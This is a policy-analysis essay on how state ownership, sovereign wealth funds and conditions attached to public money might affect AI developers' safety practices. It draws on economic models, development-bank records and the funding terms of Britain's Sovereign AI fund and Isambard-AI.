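R Street's strongest example of political control is the French government's intervention at the carmaker Renault in 2015. The board wanted to keep a rule of one vote per share. The government blocked the proposal by temporarily raising its stake from 15% to almost 20%, at a cost of about $1.3 billion. A French law that gives long-term shareholders double votes then increased its power. In the United States, the Trump administration used a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Both cases weaken the claim that small stakes are harmless, because special voting rights can give a government far more power than its share of the equity.

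David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, worries most about control over information. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that he warned nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He fears that officials could use AI to rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and watch the public. Huddleston and DeHaven likewise ask whether a government shareholder might restrict criticism or access users' data. A developer could help officials misuse AI in these ways and still be very careful about accidents. But political control would weaken safety discipline if officials ordered a company to remove a safeguard that got in their way.

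But governments can also apply this pressure without owning shares. Huddleston and DeHaven recount that when Anthropic refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, the government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". They argue that the government could have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier instead. Political control could also improve safety. Sanders wants the government to have votes and board seats so that it can block decisions that would harm the public. Whether it used these powers that way would depend on the officials in charge, and a later government would inherit them.

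### What the view predicts

If owning shares makes governments lenient, regulators are likely to open fewer cases against state-owned companies than against private ones, and to impose smaller penalties for the same violations. The gap is likely to grow with the size of the state's stake and shrink when an independent fund holds the shares.

By early July 2026 OpenAI had offered the US government a stake, while Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). If the government buys into only one of them, researchers could test whether ownership affects regulation by comparing how regulators treat both companies before and after the purchase. Comparing them only afterwards would be misleading, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

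If companies take less care because they expect the state to rescue them, those most confident of rescue should spend less on precautions and buy less accident insurance than similar companies. Cheap borrowing would be weaker evidence, because lenders may expect the state to cover a company's commercial losses but not to rescue it after an accident. Privatisation should make a company more careful only if its managers stop expecting help.

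If the argument about national champions is right, developers will test models for less time before release once a state has invested in them, especially after a foreign competitor releases a stronger model. But if favoured companies with no state shareholder cut their testing just as much, rivalry is a more likely cause than state ownership.

Political steering should show up in the timing of changes to a company's safeguards. If a developer dropped a restriction on military use soon after a new minister took office, with no new test results to justify the change, that would be good evidence of steering. To attribute the change to state ownership, researchers would also need to find that developers without a state shareholder had kept similar restrictions.

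## The case that public ownership strengthens safety discipline

Supporters of public ownership argue that a private shareholder can ignore harm to others. In the worked example, nine-tenths of the harm from an accident falls on people other than the developer. A government can't ignore that harm so easily, because it pays for the hospitals that treat the victims and the victims can vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argued that companies, unlike a state project, don't have to take account of the risks they impose on others.

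Governments sometimes pay heavily to protect their citizens. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But the government didn't own the businesses that closed, so this is better evidence that governments care about their citizens than evidence that they need shares in companies to protect them. A government can also make private owners bear more of the harm. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them could pay.

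A state may also ignore harm outside its borders. Suppose the US government owned the developer and counted only harm to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. If an accident's harm fell evenly on everyone, the risk in the worked example would fall from 2% to about 1.5%, compared with 0.2% if the government counted everybody. The state may also neglect future people, who don't vote either, though this may matter less because Jones's case for heavy spending on safety holds even if later generations are given no value.

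### When safety can't be written into a contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) makes the best-known formal argument for public ownership. It asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, with prisons as the main example. A contract can specify how many meals prisoners get, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever owns the prison decides whatever the contract leaves open.

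In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but does damage b(e) to quality. Improving quality produces a benefit β(i), net of the cost of carrying out the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money, so the manager stops when one more unit of effort would bring in exactly one unit of money. A prime mark in the table means the gain or damage from that extra unit of effort.

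| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 (too much) | β′/2 = 1 (too little) |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 (too little) | (λ/2)β′ = 1 (too little) |

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval, and it ignores the marginal damage, b′, because the public bears it. To get paid for a quality improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and it keeps half the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the damage counts against any cost cut. But the manager gets at most half the net gain, and less if the government could hire someone else to carry out the same idea. The parameter λ measures how hard the manager is to replace, from 0 if the government can do so at no loss to 1 if nobody else could do the job.

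If a cost cut would save $10 million and do $9 million of damage, it would be worth up to $10 million of effort to a private owner but only up to $500,000 to an irreplaceable public manager.

In the model, private ownership is better when cost-cutting does little damage, or when there are few costs to cut and public managers have weak incentives to improve quality. Public ownership is better when the damage is almost as large as the savings, and either quality improvements are unimportant or public managers are hard to replace. Private provision is always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be higher or lower.

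Hart and colleagues thought the case for public ownership applied to prisons, though they had little evidence. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluation played down the gap because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

A contract can easily specify some safety work, such as running a named test. It is much harder to specify how persistently testers should try to make a model misbehave, or when a strange result deserves another month's investigation. An AI developer could cut back on this work to save money without breaking any rule. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, which implies that stricter regulation wouldn't entirely solve the problem.

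The model also assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. In the worked example, the precautions that a private developer omits would have prevented harm worth about four times their cost, so the case for public control is stronger there than in the model. But AI safety also depends on inventing better methods, and in the model public managers have less incentive to do so. When cost-cutting is dangerous and innovation is valuable, the model does not clearly favour public or private ownership. Hart and colleagues reached the same conclusion about schools. They favoured private suppliers for weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a government can write performance requirements into the contract. If researchers found tests that reliably measured how dangerous an AI model was, governments could write safety requirements into contracts in the same way, and the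 case for private developers would be stronger.

Later work gives further reasons for caution. Shleifer, who co-wrote the model, concluded in *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998) that governments can often meet social goals through contracts and regulation, without ownership. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues that public managers have weak incentives because their budget constraints are softer, and so because they expect to be rescued, which is the same expectation that worries critics of state ownership.

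The argument also requires the state to have control. A public manager considers the damage a change would do because the government can refuse the change, but a sovereign fund with 3% of a developer can't refuse anything unless it has negotiated a veto. The model therefore provides little reason to think that the small stakes most state funds hold strengthen safety discipline.

### A fund that owns part of everything

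A small stake could still encourage caution if the fund also owns the companies that an accident would hurt. In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna describe a growing body of research on "universal owners", investors so diversified that they lose when one of their companies harms another. If criminals used an AI model to shut down banks, a fund that owned shares in the developer and the banks would lose on both.

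A fund that holds 1% of every company loses as much from a dollar lost by a bank as it gains from a dollar earned by an AI developer. If it raises its stake in the developer to 5%, it gains five times as much from the developer's dollar as it loses from the bank's. The larger stake gives the fund more influence over the developer but less financial reason to use that influence to protect the bank. Harm to people counts only to the extent that it lowers the profits of companies the fund owns.

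Corporation tax already makes the US government a kind of universal owner, with a claim on 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. Buying half of a developer would raise its claim on that company's profits to about 60 cents per dollar, while its claim on other companies' profits would stay at 21 cents. A treasury that cared only about revenue would then treat a dollar of damage to other firms as equal to about 35 cents of the developer's profit. Before the purchase, it would have treated a dollar of damage as equal to a dollar of the developer's profit.

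A fund that owns several rival developers might discourage them from racing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that labs fear antitrust investigations if they cooperate on safety. A commentary published by Nepal News proposed that large asset owners use a neutral non-profit to set common disclosure standards, and argued that this would avoid the antitrust problem. But a fund that wants returns could instead use its influence to raise prices, or to end a costly contest without adding any safety work. It would reliably favor a slower race only if it expected racing to destroy more value than it created.

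### Can public money wait?

Belfield expects companies to hurry because of market competition, pressure from shareholders and limited cash. A state has more money and could let a developer test a model for another six months without running out. But Belfield also expects national projects to release systems quickly if governments see an advantage in being first, so state funding removes only part of the pressure to hurry.

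A public fund may also need cash. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion on a fund of $7 trillion. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Because the fund would own half of the companies, they would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends for it to receive the full amount. Voters who expected a yearly payment might be less patient with a delayed product than a venture capitalist would.

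### Votes and board seats in the Sanders bill

A director can question managers before they make a decision, whereas a regulator usually relies on company reports and inspections. In a newspaper article on his plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board and the power to block harmful decisions. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, followed on 18 June 2026, but the board powers it would grant are less definite.

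The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including chipmakers and data-centre operators as well as developers. Each would issue enough new shares to give the fund half of every class, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed under each company's voting rules.

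With half the votes, the Commission could block any shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but shareholders seldom vote on when to release a model. If the Commission's directors held half the board seats, they could defeat a motion to approve a release, but they would need another director's support to require managers to seek approval.

The bill's most useful provision for safety would let the Commission's directors put public safety ahead of the company's profits and prevent other shareholders from suing them for it. However, public safety is one of five goals, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill doesn't rank them.

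The bill also forbids the Commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. That could rule out asking every developer to test for an extra two months, even though a shared delay would hurt each of them far less than delaying alone. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the Commission's directors have the same goals. The ban on bailouts covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still rescue a company with other funds.

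An owner gains little from access if it can't interpret what it sees. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) studied how the US government might run a single project to build AI that matches people at all intellectual work. Because technical teams would be the first to know of any danger, she recommends that they report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed ability. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over new training runs. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, and warns that a careless one could do more damage than the present arrangement.

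A summary of the Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says one commissioner would have "AI safety expertise", but the bill itself would accept experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. The bill excludes anyone who worked for a covered company in the previous two years. This reduces conflicts of interest but also rules out many people with current knowledge. The bill also caps staff pay at the lowest level of the federal scale for senior officials, so the Commission would struggle to compete with developers for researchers.

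### Nationalisation and partnership

Several proposals for public stakes mainly seek a share of the profits. Roll Call reports that President Trump spoke of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, and that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Sanders wants a share of the profits too, but he also wants the public to be able to "say no" to harmful developments. A scholar of sovereign wealth funds wrote in Fortune (2026) that professional investors typically run such funds, with concrete investment goals, so the fund Sanders proposes would be unusual.

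In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that, if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn their research side into national laboratories and run their computing side like a public utility. Their main aims are public benefit and democratic oversight, including ad-free models and properly licensed training data. Safety could also improve, because the laboratories would stop trying to build AI that replaces people and would run fewer competing training projects.

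The plan resembles a rescue, but it need not make managers less careful, because Schneier and Sanders oppose payouts for executives and investors. They concede that it is unclear when any failure would happen. Both companies filed to go public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

Belfield's proposal puts more weight on safety. He wants the United States, its allies and leading companies to train the most advanced models together, in a partnership like the one that built the F-35 fighter. He ranks this above a national project and private companies on safety. He argues that the allies' lead over other countries would reduce the pressure to hurry, and that their involvement would force decision-makers to share and discuss evidence. He ranks a national project first for security against theft, but last for the risk of misuse. He bases these rankings on judgment rather than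 data. He also rates the allied project as the hardest to achieve. The companies would still profit from the models, so some commercial pressure would remain.

Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. *Soft Nationalization* likewise expects the US government to gain control gradually through many separate policies, with a full takeover as a last resort.

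A state owner might also keep a developer's existing priorities. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety, and attributes this to an economy organised around growth. Governments also want growth, so by this argument public ownership would help only if the government changed its aims.

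### What the view predicts

If public owners care about harm to citizens, we would expect the developers they control to do more of the safety work that brings little commercial benefit, such as reporting incidents. We would also expect those developers to take more care over dangers at home than over equally serious dangers abroad.

Hart and colleagues' model suggests that publicly controlled developers will have higher costs. The safety advantage of public control should be largest in work that outsiders can't measure, and small or absent where a contract can require a reliable test. A passive minority stake should make little difference to costs or safety.

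If diversification makes investors careful, funds with broad holdings should support costly safety measures more often than funds concentrated in AI. They should support these measures most strongly when AI endangers other companies they own. If they support only measures that also raise the developers' profits, the ordinary desire for returns would explain their votes just as well.

State money that doesn't require quick returns should matter most to developers that are short of cash. These developers are likely to test models for longer before release after a state invests, while developers that already had plenty of money are likely to change little. Public directors on the board should help developers find problems earlier, but mainly if those directors have technical staff.

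## Conditions on public money: the case for them and their record

People who favour conditional finance think public money makes a developer careful only if the funder can withhold it after the developer breaks a safety term. A lender can do this by refusing to pay the next instalment, even if it owns no shares. Supporters of this approach think it matters little who holds the shares, because a government can own a large share of a developer and still have no power to make it test a model.

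Conditions have practical advantages over ownership. A minister can write one into next year's grants without nationalising anything. A condition can also require work that brings a developer little profit, such as reporting incidents, and it can work even if managers don't care about the public, provided a breach costs the developer more than compliance. If this view is right, two developers with the same owner but different funding terms should behave differently, and selling the state's shares should change little if the terms stay in force.

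### Two proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has proposed conditions on the use of publicly funded supercomputers. Its report *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the European Union, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. It suggests that users might have to publish their findings and share the models they train. The terms could also require safety testing that regulators and standards bodies help design.

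They worried more about large companies training models on public machines and keeping all the value than about accidents, and they mentioned safety testing only briefly. They also conceded that the specific mechanisms "remain underdeveloped" and that overly strict terms could deter useful research. One of their suggestions, requiring developers to share their trained models, could make caution harder, because a developer can't recall a model that other people have already copied if somebody later finds a dangerous ability in it.

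The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, wants much tougher terms. Its proposal, *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, would attach them to every kind of federal support for data centres, including grants, loans, guarantees, tax breaks and faster permits. A company that broke a condition would automatically repay part of the money, in proportion to the breach. Repeated breaches would end the support, trigger repayment with interest and disqualify the company from future help. The government would check compliance against independent records, such as audited electricity bills, rather than the company's own statements.

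The duties concern data centres and cover renewable energy, water, wages, local approval, share buybacks and executive pay, which AI Now would cap at $5 million until stronger regulation is in place. None requires a developer to test a model. AI Now also considers ownership relevant, since it wants any data centre on federal land to belong to public research institutions. It would rather repeal the subsidies than attach conditions to them.

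AI Now's detailed enforcement plan does not include a duty to make models safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests such a duty but does not detail how to enforce it. A government could combine the two, but safety is harder to verify than a data centre's electricity use, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is the way a utility's meter measures power consumption.

### What makes a condition bind

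A funder can enforce a condition only if an outsider can tell whether the developer has met it. A lender has no clear ground to stop paying if the condition is to "develop AI responsibly", but it does if the developer must give a named laboratory 30 days with the model before release and send the lender the laboratory's report. The condition also has to cover the whole company, because money is easy to move around. AI Now describes how BAE Systems, Inc. received a $35 million award under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, in the middle of a share buyback programme worth billions. The law barred recipients from spending the subsidy on buybacks, but it didn't stop a company from spending the subsidy on a factory and its own cash on its shares. Similarly, a developer barred from doing risky research on public chips can do it on private ones.

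Somebody also has to check whether the developer is meeting the conditions, because its own report is weak evidence when admitting a breach would lose it money. An inspector needs access to the model, staff who know how to test it, and permission to share the results with the funder. A lender is unlikely to have such staff, but it could pay an outside laboratory or ask a government testing body to do the work.

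The timing of payments determines how much the funder can still withhold. Suppose a government promises a developer $1 billion in four equal instalments. It can threaten to withhold the whole sum at the start, but only $250 million after the third payment. If the developer finishes training around then, the government has less leverage when the developer decides whether to release the model. The government could keep more leverage by making the final payment larger or reserving the right to reclaim earlier ones. But that right is of little use if the developer has spent the money and has no other assets.

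A funder must also be willing to carry out its threat. Cancelling a large loan might bankrupt the developer and waste the public money already spent, so the developer's managers may doubt that the funder would do it. A smaller, automatic deduction is easier to believe. But penalising every accident would give developers a reason to hide accidents, so it would be safer to penalise failure to report them.

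Finally, conditions work only if the developer can't get money as cheaply elsewhere. As the earlier penalty calculation showed, a borrower that can refinance loses only the difference between two interest rates. Conditions are therefore likely to bind small companies and anyone short of compute, and to have the least effect on the richest developers, whose models are usually the most capable and could do the most harm. A company that can raise $65 billion in one round, as Anthropic did in May 2026, can turn down a public loan whose terms it dislikes.

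This also makes the effect of conditions hard to measure. A developer that already tests its models carefully gives up little by accepting a testing condition, while a careless one may prefer private money. The recipients would then have better safety records than other companies even if the condition had changed nobody's behaviour.

### Should the lender pay for accidents?

A public lender that lost money whenever its borrower hurt somebody would have its own reason to enforce the loan's terms. American courts had already held some lenders responsible for their borrowers' pollution when the economist Rohan Pitchford published *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995). He showed that making lenders liable can either lower or raise the accident rate.

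In his model, lenders can't observe how careful a borrower is, and competition keeps their average profit at zero. A lender that might have to pay for an accident charges more to cover the risk. A serious accident leaves the borrower with nothing, so the lender can collect the extra charge only when no accident happens. The borrower's owners therefore profit less when there is no accident, which gives them less reason to avoid one.

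The earlier worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the developer is worth $10 billion to its owners after it has repaid its loan, and an accident would cost them all of it. The owners accept a 2% risk of an accident. Now suppose the lender has to pay the other $90 billion of harm. To break even, it must collect about $2.45 billion more when there is no accident. The owners then have about $7.55 billion to lose, and the risk they accept rises to about 2.6%.

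When liability is smaller, increasing it reduces the risk of an accident. If courts make the developer and its lender pay only $5 billion between them, the owners accept a 4% risk. Raising the total to $10 billion halves that risk, because the lender can pass the whole amount on to the owners through the loan contract. Above $10 billion, the owners have nothing more to lose, so extra liability only raises the price of the loan. Pitchford concluded that partial lender liability can prevent more accidents than full liability.

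The result changes if the lender can observe precautions and insist on them. A lender that had to pay for all the harm would then require the $780 million of safety spending that is best for society, and the risk would fall to 0.2%. Lender liability is therefore most useful when the lender can inspect. Pitchford's result also relies on lenders having little bargaining power, as the economist Dieter Balkenborg showed in a 2001 comment on the paper.

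Badly drafted liability rules can also discourage inspection. In 1990 an American appeals court held that a lender could be liable for a borrower's toxic waste if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower handled the waste. A bank could reduce its risk by avoiding such involvement, when the public needed it to watch more closely. Congress narrowed the rule in 1996. A law that made public funders liable for AI accidents would need to protect, or at least not punish, those that inspected most closely.

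### The record of the development banks

Public development banks have attached environmental and social conditions to their loans for decades. They usually neither control nor regulate their borrowers, so the effect of the conditions is easier to separate from the effects of ownership.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, has one of the most widely copied systems. Its eight Performance Standards cover risk assessment, working conditions, pollution, community health and safety, resettlement, biodiversity, indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. Before lending, IFC staff compare a project with the standards and agree a plan with dates for closing any gaps. The plan becomes part of the loan contract. The borrower then sends regular reports, IFC staff visit riskier projects, and the IFC can use the contract's remedies if the borrower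 won't comply. People who think a project has harmed them can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which is independent of the IFC's management.

The Tata Mundra coal plant in Gujarat, India, shows how this system can fail even though, on paper, it has most of the features that make a condition binding. In 2008 the IFC approved a $450 million loan for the 4,000-megawatt plant, a little over a tenth of its cost. The contract required the company to follow an environmental and social plan and allowed the IFC to withdraw its support if the company didn't. In 2011 an association of local fishing people complained to the CAO that warm water from the plant was reducing their catch and that coal dust was spoiling the fish they dried.

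The CAO's audit, published in 2013, found that the IFC had not ensured that the company properly assessed the plant's effects on fishing families who lived on the shore for part of the year. By then all the plant's generating units were running. The most useful time to enforce the condition was before construction, when the company still needed money and could have changed the design of its cooling system. The IFC disputed several findings and didn't withdraw its loan.

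Some of the residents then sued the IFC in the United States, where it has its headquarters, in *Jam v. IFC*. Two lower courts dismissed the suit because they believed international organisations had almost complete immunity. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to one, that such organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally doesn't cover commercial activity in the United States. The residents still lost, because the lower courts found that the case essentially concerned conduct in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022.

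The lawsuit therefore made it possible to hold a public lender liable for failing to supervise a borrower, but the IFC itself didn't have to pay, and the courts never decided whether it had been negligent. In Pitchford's terms, the IFC could inspect the borrower but faced little liability if it didn't.

A single failure can't show how well safeguards work overall. *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010), the Independent Evaluation Group's review of World Bank Group projects, found inadequate environmental and social supervision in more than a third of the World Bank projects it examined. It still judged the safeguards worthwhile because they had helped to avoid or reduce harm in high-risk projects.

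The figure on supervision is the more reliable of these findings, since reviewers could check it against project files. They would have needed similar projects without safeguards to know how much harm the safeguards prevented, but the bank applies its policies to all its risky loans. A comparison with privately financed projects would face the selection problem described above. The review is therefore good evidence that lenders often fail to check their own conditions, but weaker evidence about how much the conditions achieve when lenders do check.

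The bank's staff had a reason to neglect supervision, because a development bank's purpose is to lend and its officers have to work with the borrower for years. Officials at a state AI fund who want the companies they finance to succeed could face the same temptation.

### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

Britain launched its Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 with £500 million. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes investments of up to £10 million in young companies, alongside private investors and on "market terms". The fund also offers free time on public supercomputers. Its areas of interest include AI governance and safety.

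But investing in companies that make safety tools is different from requiring every company in the portfolio to be safe. Under Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the fund vets companies before they receive its shares or compute, then expects them to obey the law, including British copyright law. The offer doesn't mention testing models before release, reporting incidents or protecting weights from theft.

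A promise to obey the law adds little by itself, because the company already has to obey it. The promise might let the fund impose its own penalty for a breach, but its effect on safety still depends on what the law requires.

The fund's objectives are mostly economic. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would judge the fund by its success in growing companies, anchoring them in Britain, attracting private capital and strengthening the country's AI industry. He also named the usual controls on public money. An independent committee makes most investment decisions, which protects them from political favouritism. But the committee has little reason to turn down a promising company over safety if nobody judges the committee on safety.

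Members of the House of Lords questioned the government about the fund's terms in June, but none asked about dangerous models (Hansard, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). One asked whether the fund would support companies that train on copyrighted work abroad without a licence. The minister replied that supported companies are "expected to comply" with UK law, and that recipients of compute must obey copyright law during the funded activity. She did not rule out supporting companies that train abroad.

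#### Location and commercial terms

One of the fund's central aims is to keep companies in Britain, but it seems to rely on persuasion to do so. When the fund launched, *State capital meets supercomputing*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, observed that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. It wasn't yet clear whether this one would. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, later concluded that the fund "does not require its investee companies to remain in the UK". However, a start-up that wants compute must carry out substantial AI research in the country.

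Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, reported from freedom-of-information disclosures that more than a third of the companies the fund backed were American-owned. This matters for enforcement as well as sovereignty, because a company with a rich owner can easily replace £10 million. One of the first recipients, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026), was Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

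Travers Smith explains that, in return for its support, the fund can take a right of first refusal, which lets it invest ahead of others when the company next raises money. Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* counted five such deals soon after the launch. The young companies involved accepted a contractual obligation that gives the state a chance to share in the profits, and the same deals could have included a safety test.

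The fund's influence shrinks as a company grows. In November it joined a funding round that raised more than £500 million for the chip designer Fractile and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund kept to its £10 million limit, it supplied no more than 2% of the round and received about 0.2% of the company. Fractile could probably have replaced the fund with another investor.

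#### The supercomputer contract

Compute gives the state a better bargaining position because so many companies want it. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour on one AI chip). Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 such chips and could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year running nonstop. The government could add a reasonable condition and still have plenty of applicants.

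The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* set out the standard contract for Isambard-AI, which the university runs. Users must comply with export controls, national security law, British laws on AI and, where relevant, the EU's AI Act. When the university needs to check compliance, they must give it information about their use. The university can suspend a user who seems to be breaking the terms, and can stop any program if necessary to protect its interests or other users. It can end access after a serious breach or if the use creates a security risk.

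These are strong powers, because the university can switch off the computer without having to sue anyone or recover money that a company has spent. But although the contract provides for inspection and a sanction, it contains no specific duty to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The reference to the AI Act fills only part of this gap. The act requires extra testing, security and incident reporting for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The September 2026 version of Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* offered each start-up up to 1 million GPU hours. A chip of the kind in Isambard-AI can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. A million hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a seventh of the threshold. The public allocation alone would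 therefore not trigger those duties, though a start-up could cross the threshold by adding compute from elsewhere.

The standard contract also bars commercial use, so start-ups with products to sell may sign different terms. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the research funding agency, also gives companies other ways to apply for time on the same computers. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours per project, and successful applicants were to receive the terms with their offer letter. One of its four selection criteria was how applicants would manage ethical issues and responsible research. That could influence who gets compute, but a selection criterion doesn't by itself let the funder act if a successful applicant later becomes careless.

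Smaller awards receive less scrutiny. For businesses that want up to 20,000 hours, UKRI (2025) promised a "light touch review" by one member of staff and access within two months. That seems sensible for a small experiment, and a long safety review would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The 2026 call also allows officials to pause any project when the computer is needed for urgent national purposes. The government could reserve the same right to pause a project if its model fails a safety test.

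The grant that paid for Isambard-AI comes closer to imposing a safety condition. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant's terms, lists AI safety research as one of the machine's purposes. It requires the university and the funder to bring ethical issues to the relevant approval body before work begins. However, this requirement applies to the project of installing and running the computer, which expressly excludes users' own research. The funder's inspection rights likewise concern how the university spent the grant.

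The university's liability terms are the reverse of lender liability. They generally cap what it would pay under the contract at £1,000 and require users to cover any claims that other people bring over their use of the machine. This protects the university from risks it can't control, but gives the supplier of the compute little financial reason to check what users train.

Suppose the government required every start-up allocated a million GPU hours to pay $500,000 for an outside safety test. If officials had a 25% chance of catching a company that skipped the test, the penalty would need to be at least $2 million to deter skipping. At a market price of $3 an hour, the full allocation would be worth $3 million, so the threat of withdrawing it would be enough at the start. Once the company had used more than a third of its hours, the rest would be worth less than $2 million and the threat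 would be too weak. The government could solve this by requiring the test early, or by refusing more compute to any company that had skipped it.

#### Who would do the inspecting?

Britain already has a public body that could inspect models, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million and the Sovereign AI fund £60 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The fund and the institute began in the same department. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported that some of the fund's staff would come from the institute, so the fund's investors may have known more about AI risks than most investors.

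In July the government broke up that department. It moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, while a renamed business department took over much of the support for innovative companies. The Cabinet Office was the lead publisher of the Fractile announcement in November, which suggests the fund moved there too. If so, the investors and testers still share a department, while the business department helps UKRI allocate the compute.

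Sharing a department would make it easier for the fund to ask the institute to test a company's model before investing. It could also put pressure on the testers if a bad result would embarrass the investors. A written condition would help by giving the institute a right to test the model and leaving the fund less room to overlook the result.

The government also depends on some of the developers it might want to restrain. The October package included a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to donate up to £200 million in model credits to it. The credits may well improve safety, but the companies could withhold them in any dispute over terms.

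### Public compute and sovereign models elsewhere

Other governments have also concentrated on location and economic benefit. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) compared the conditions of access in six jurisdictions. It listed safety requirements among the conditions that governments commonly use or consider, but the terms it recorded for each jurisdiction do not include a duty to test models for dangerous abilities. Publication and licensing requirements were the most common. The survey dates from November 2024, and governments have changed some of these programmes since.

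| Programme | Safety | Security | Location | Commercial and other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI, shares (Sovereign AI; Travers Smith) | Obey existing law | Due diligence | No duty to stay in the UK | "Market terms"; the fund may invest first in the next round |
| UK Isambard-AI, standard contract (University of Bristol) | Obey AI law and guidance | Export controls; national security law; suspension | Data only from approved places | No commercial use; share useful results |
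| EU supercomputers (Davies and Vipra) | None listed | None listed | Organisations from the EU or participating states | Publish research |
| France (Davies and Vipra) | None listed | None listed | Focus on national interests | Fit with strategic sectors; public-private partnership |
| India (Davies and Vipra) | None listed | "Government oversight" | None listed | No resale |
| China (Davies and Vipra) | Registration of large language models | None listed | Provincial or city requirements | Varies by place |

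China's registration rule comes closest to a safety condition among the programmes outside Britain. Chinese law requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment, which deals largely with forbidden content. Local governments also subsidise 40–50% of the cost of compute for some start-ups. If a company must register its model to receive the subsidy, it has a strong reason to register, but the process may be better at catching political criticism than at identifying models that could help someone build a weapon.

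In the European Union, safety duties come mainly from the AI Act, not from the terms of public finance. In December 2025, the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public development bank, agreed with the European Commission to help finance "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Like the IFC, the EIB has environmental and social standards for the projects it supports, which would let it examine a gigafactory's pollution, land use and working conditions. But these standards were designed for physical projects and don't set tests for the models that companies would train inside.

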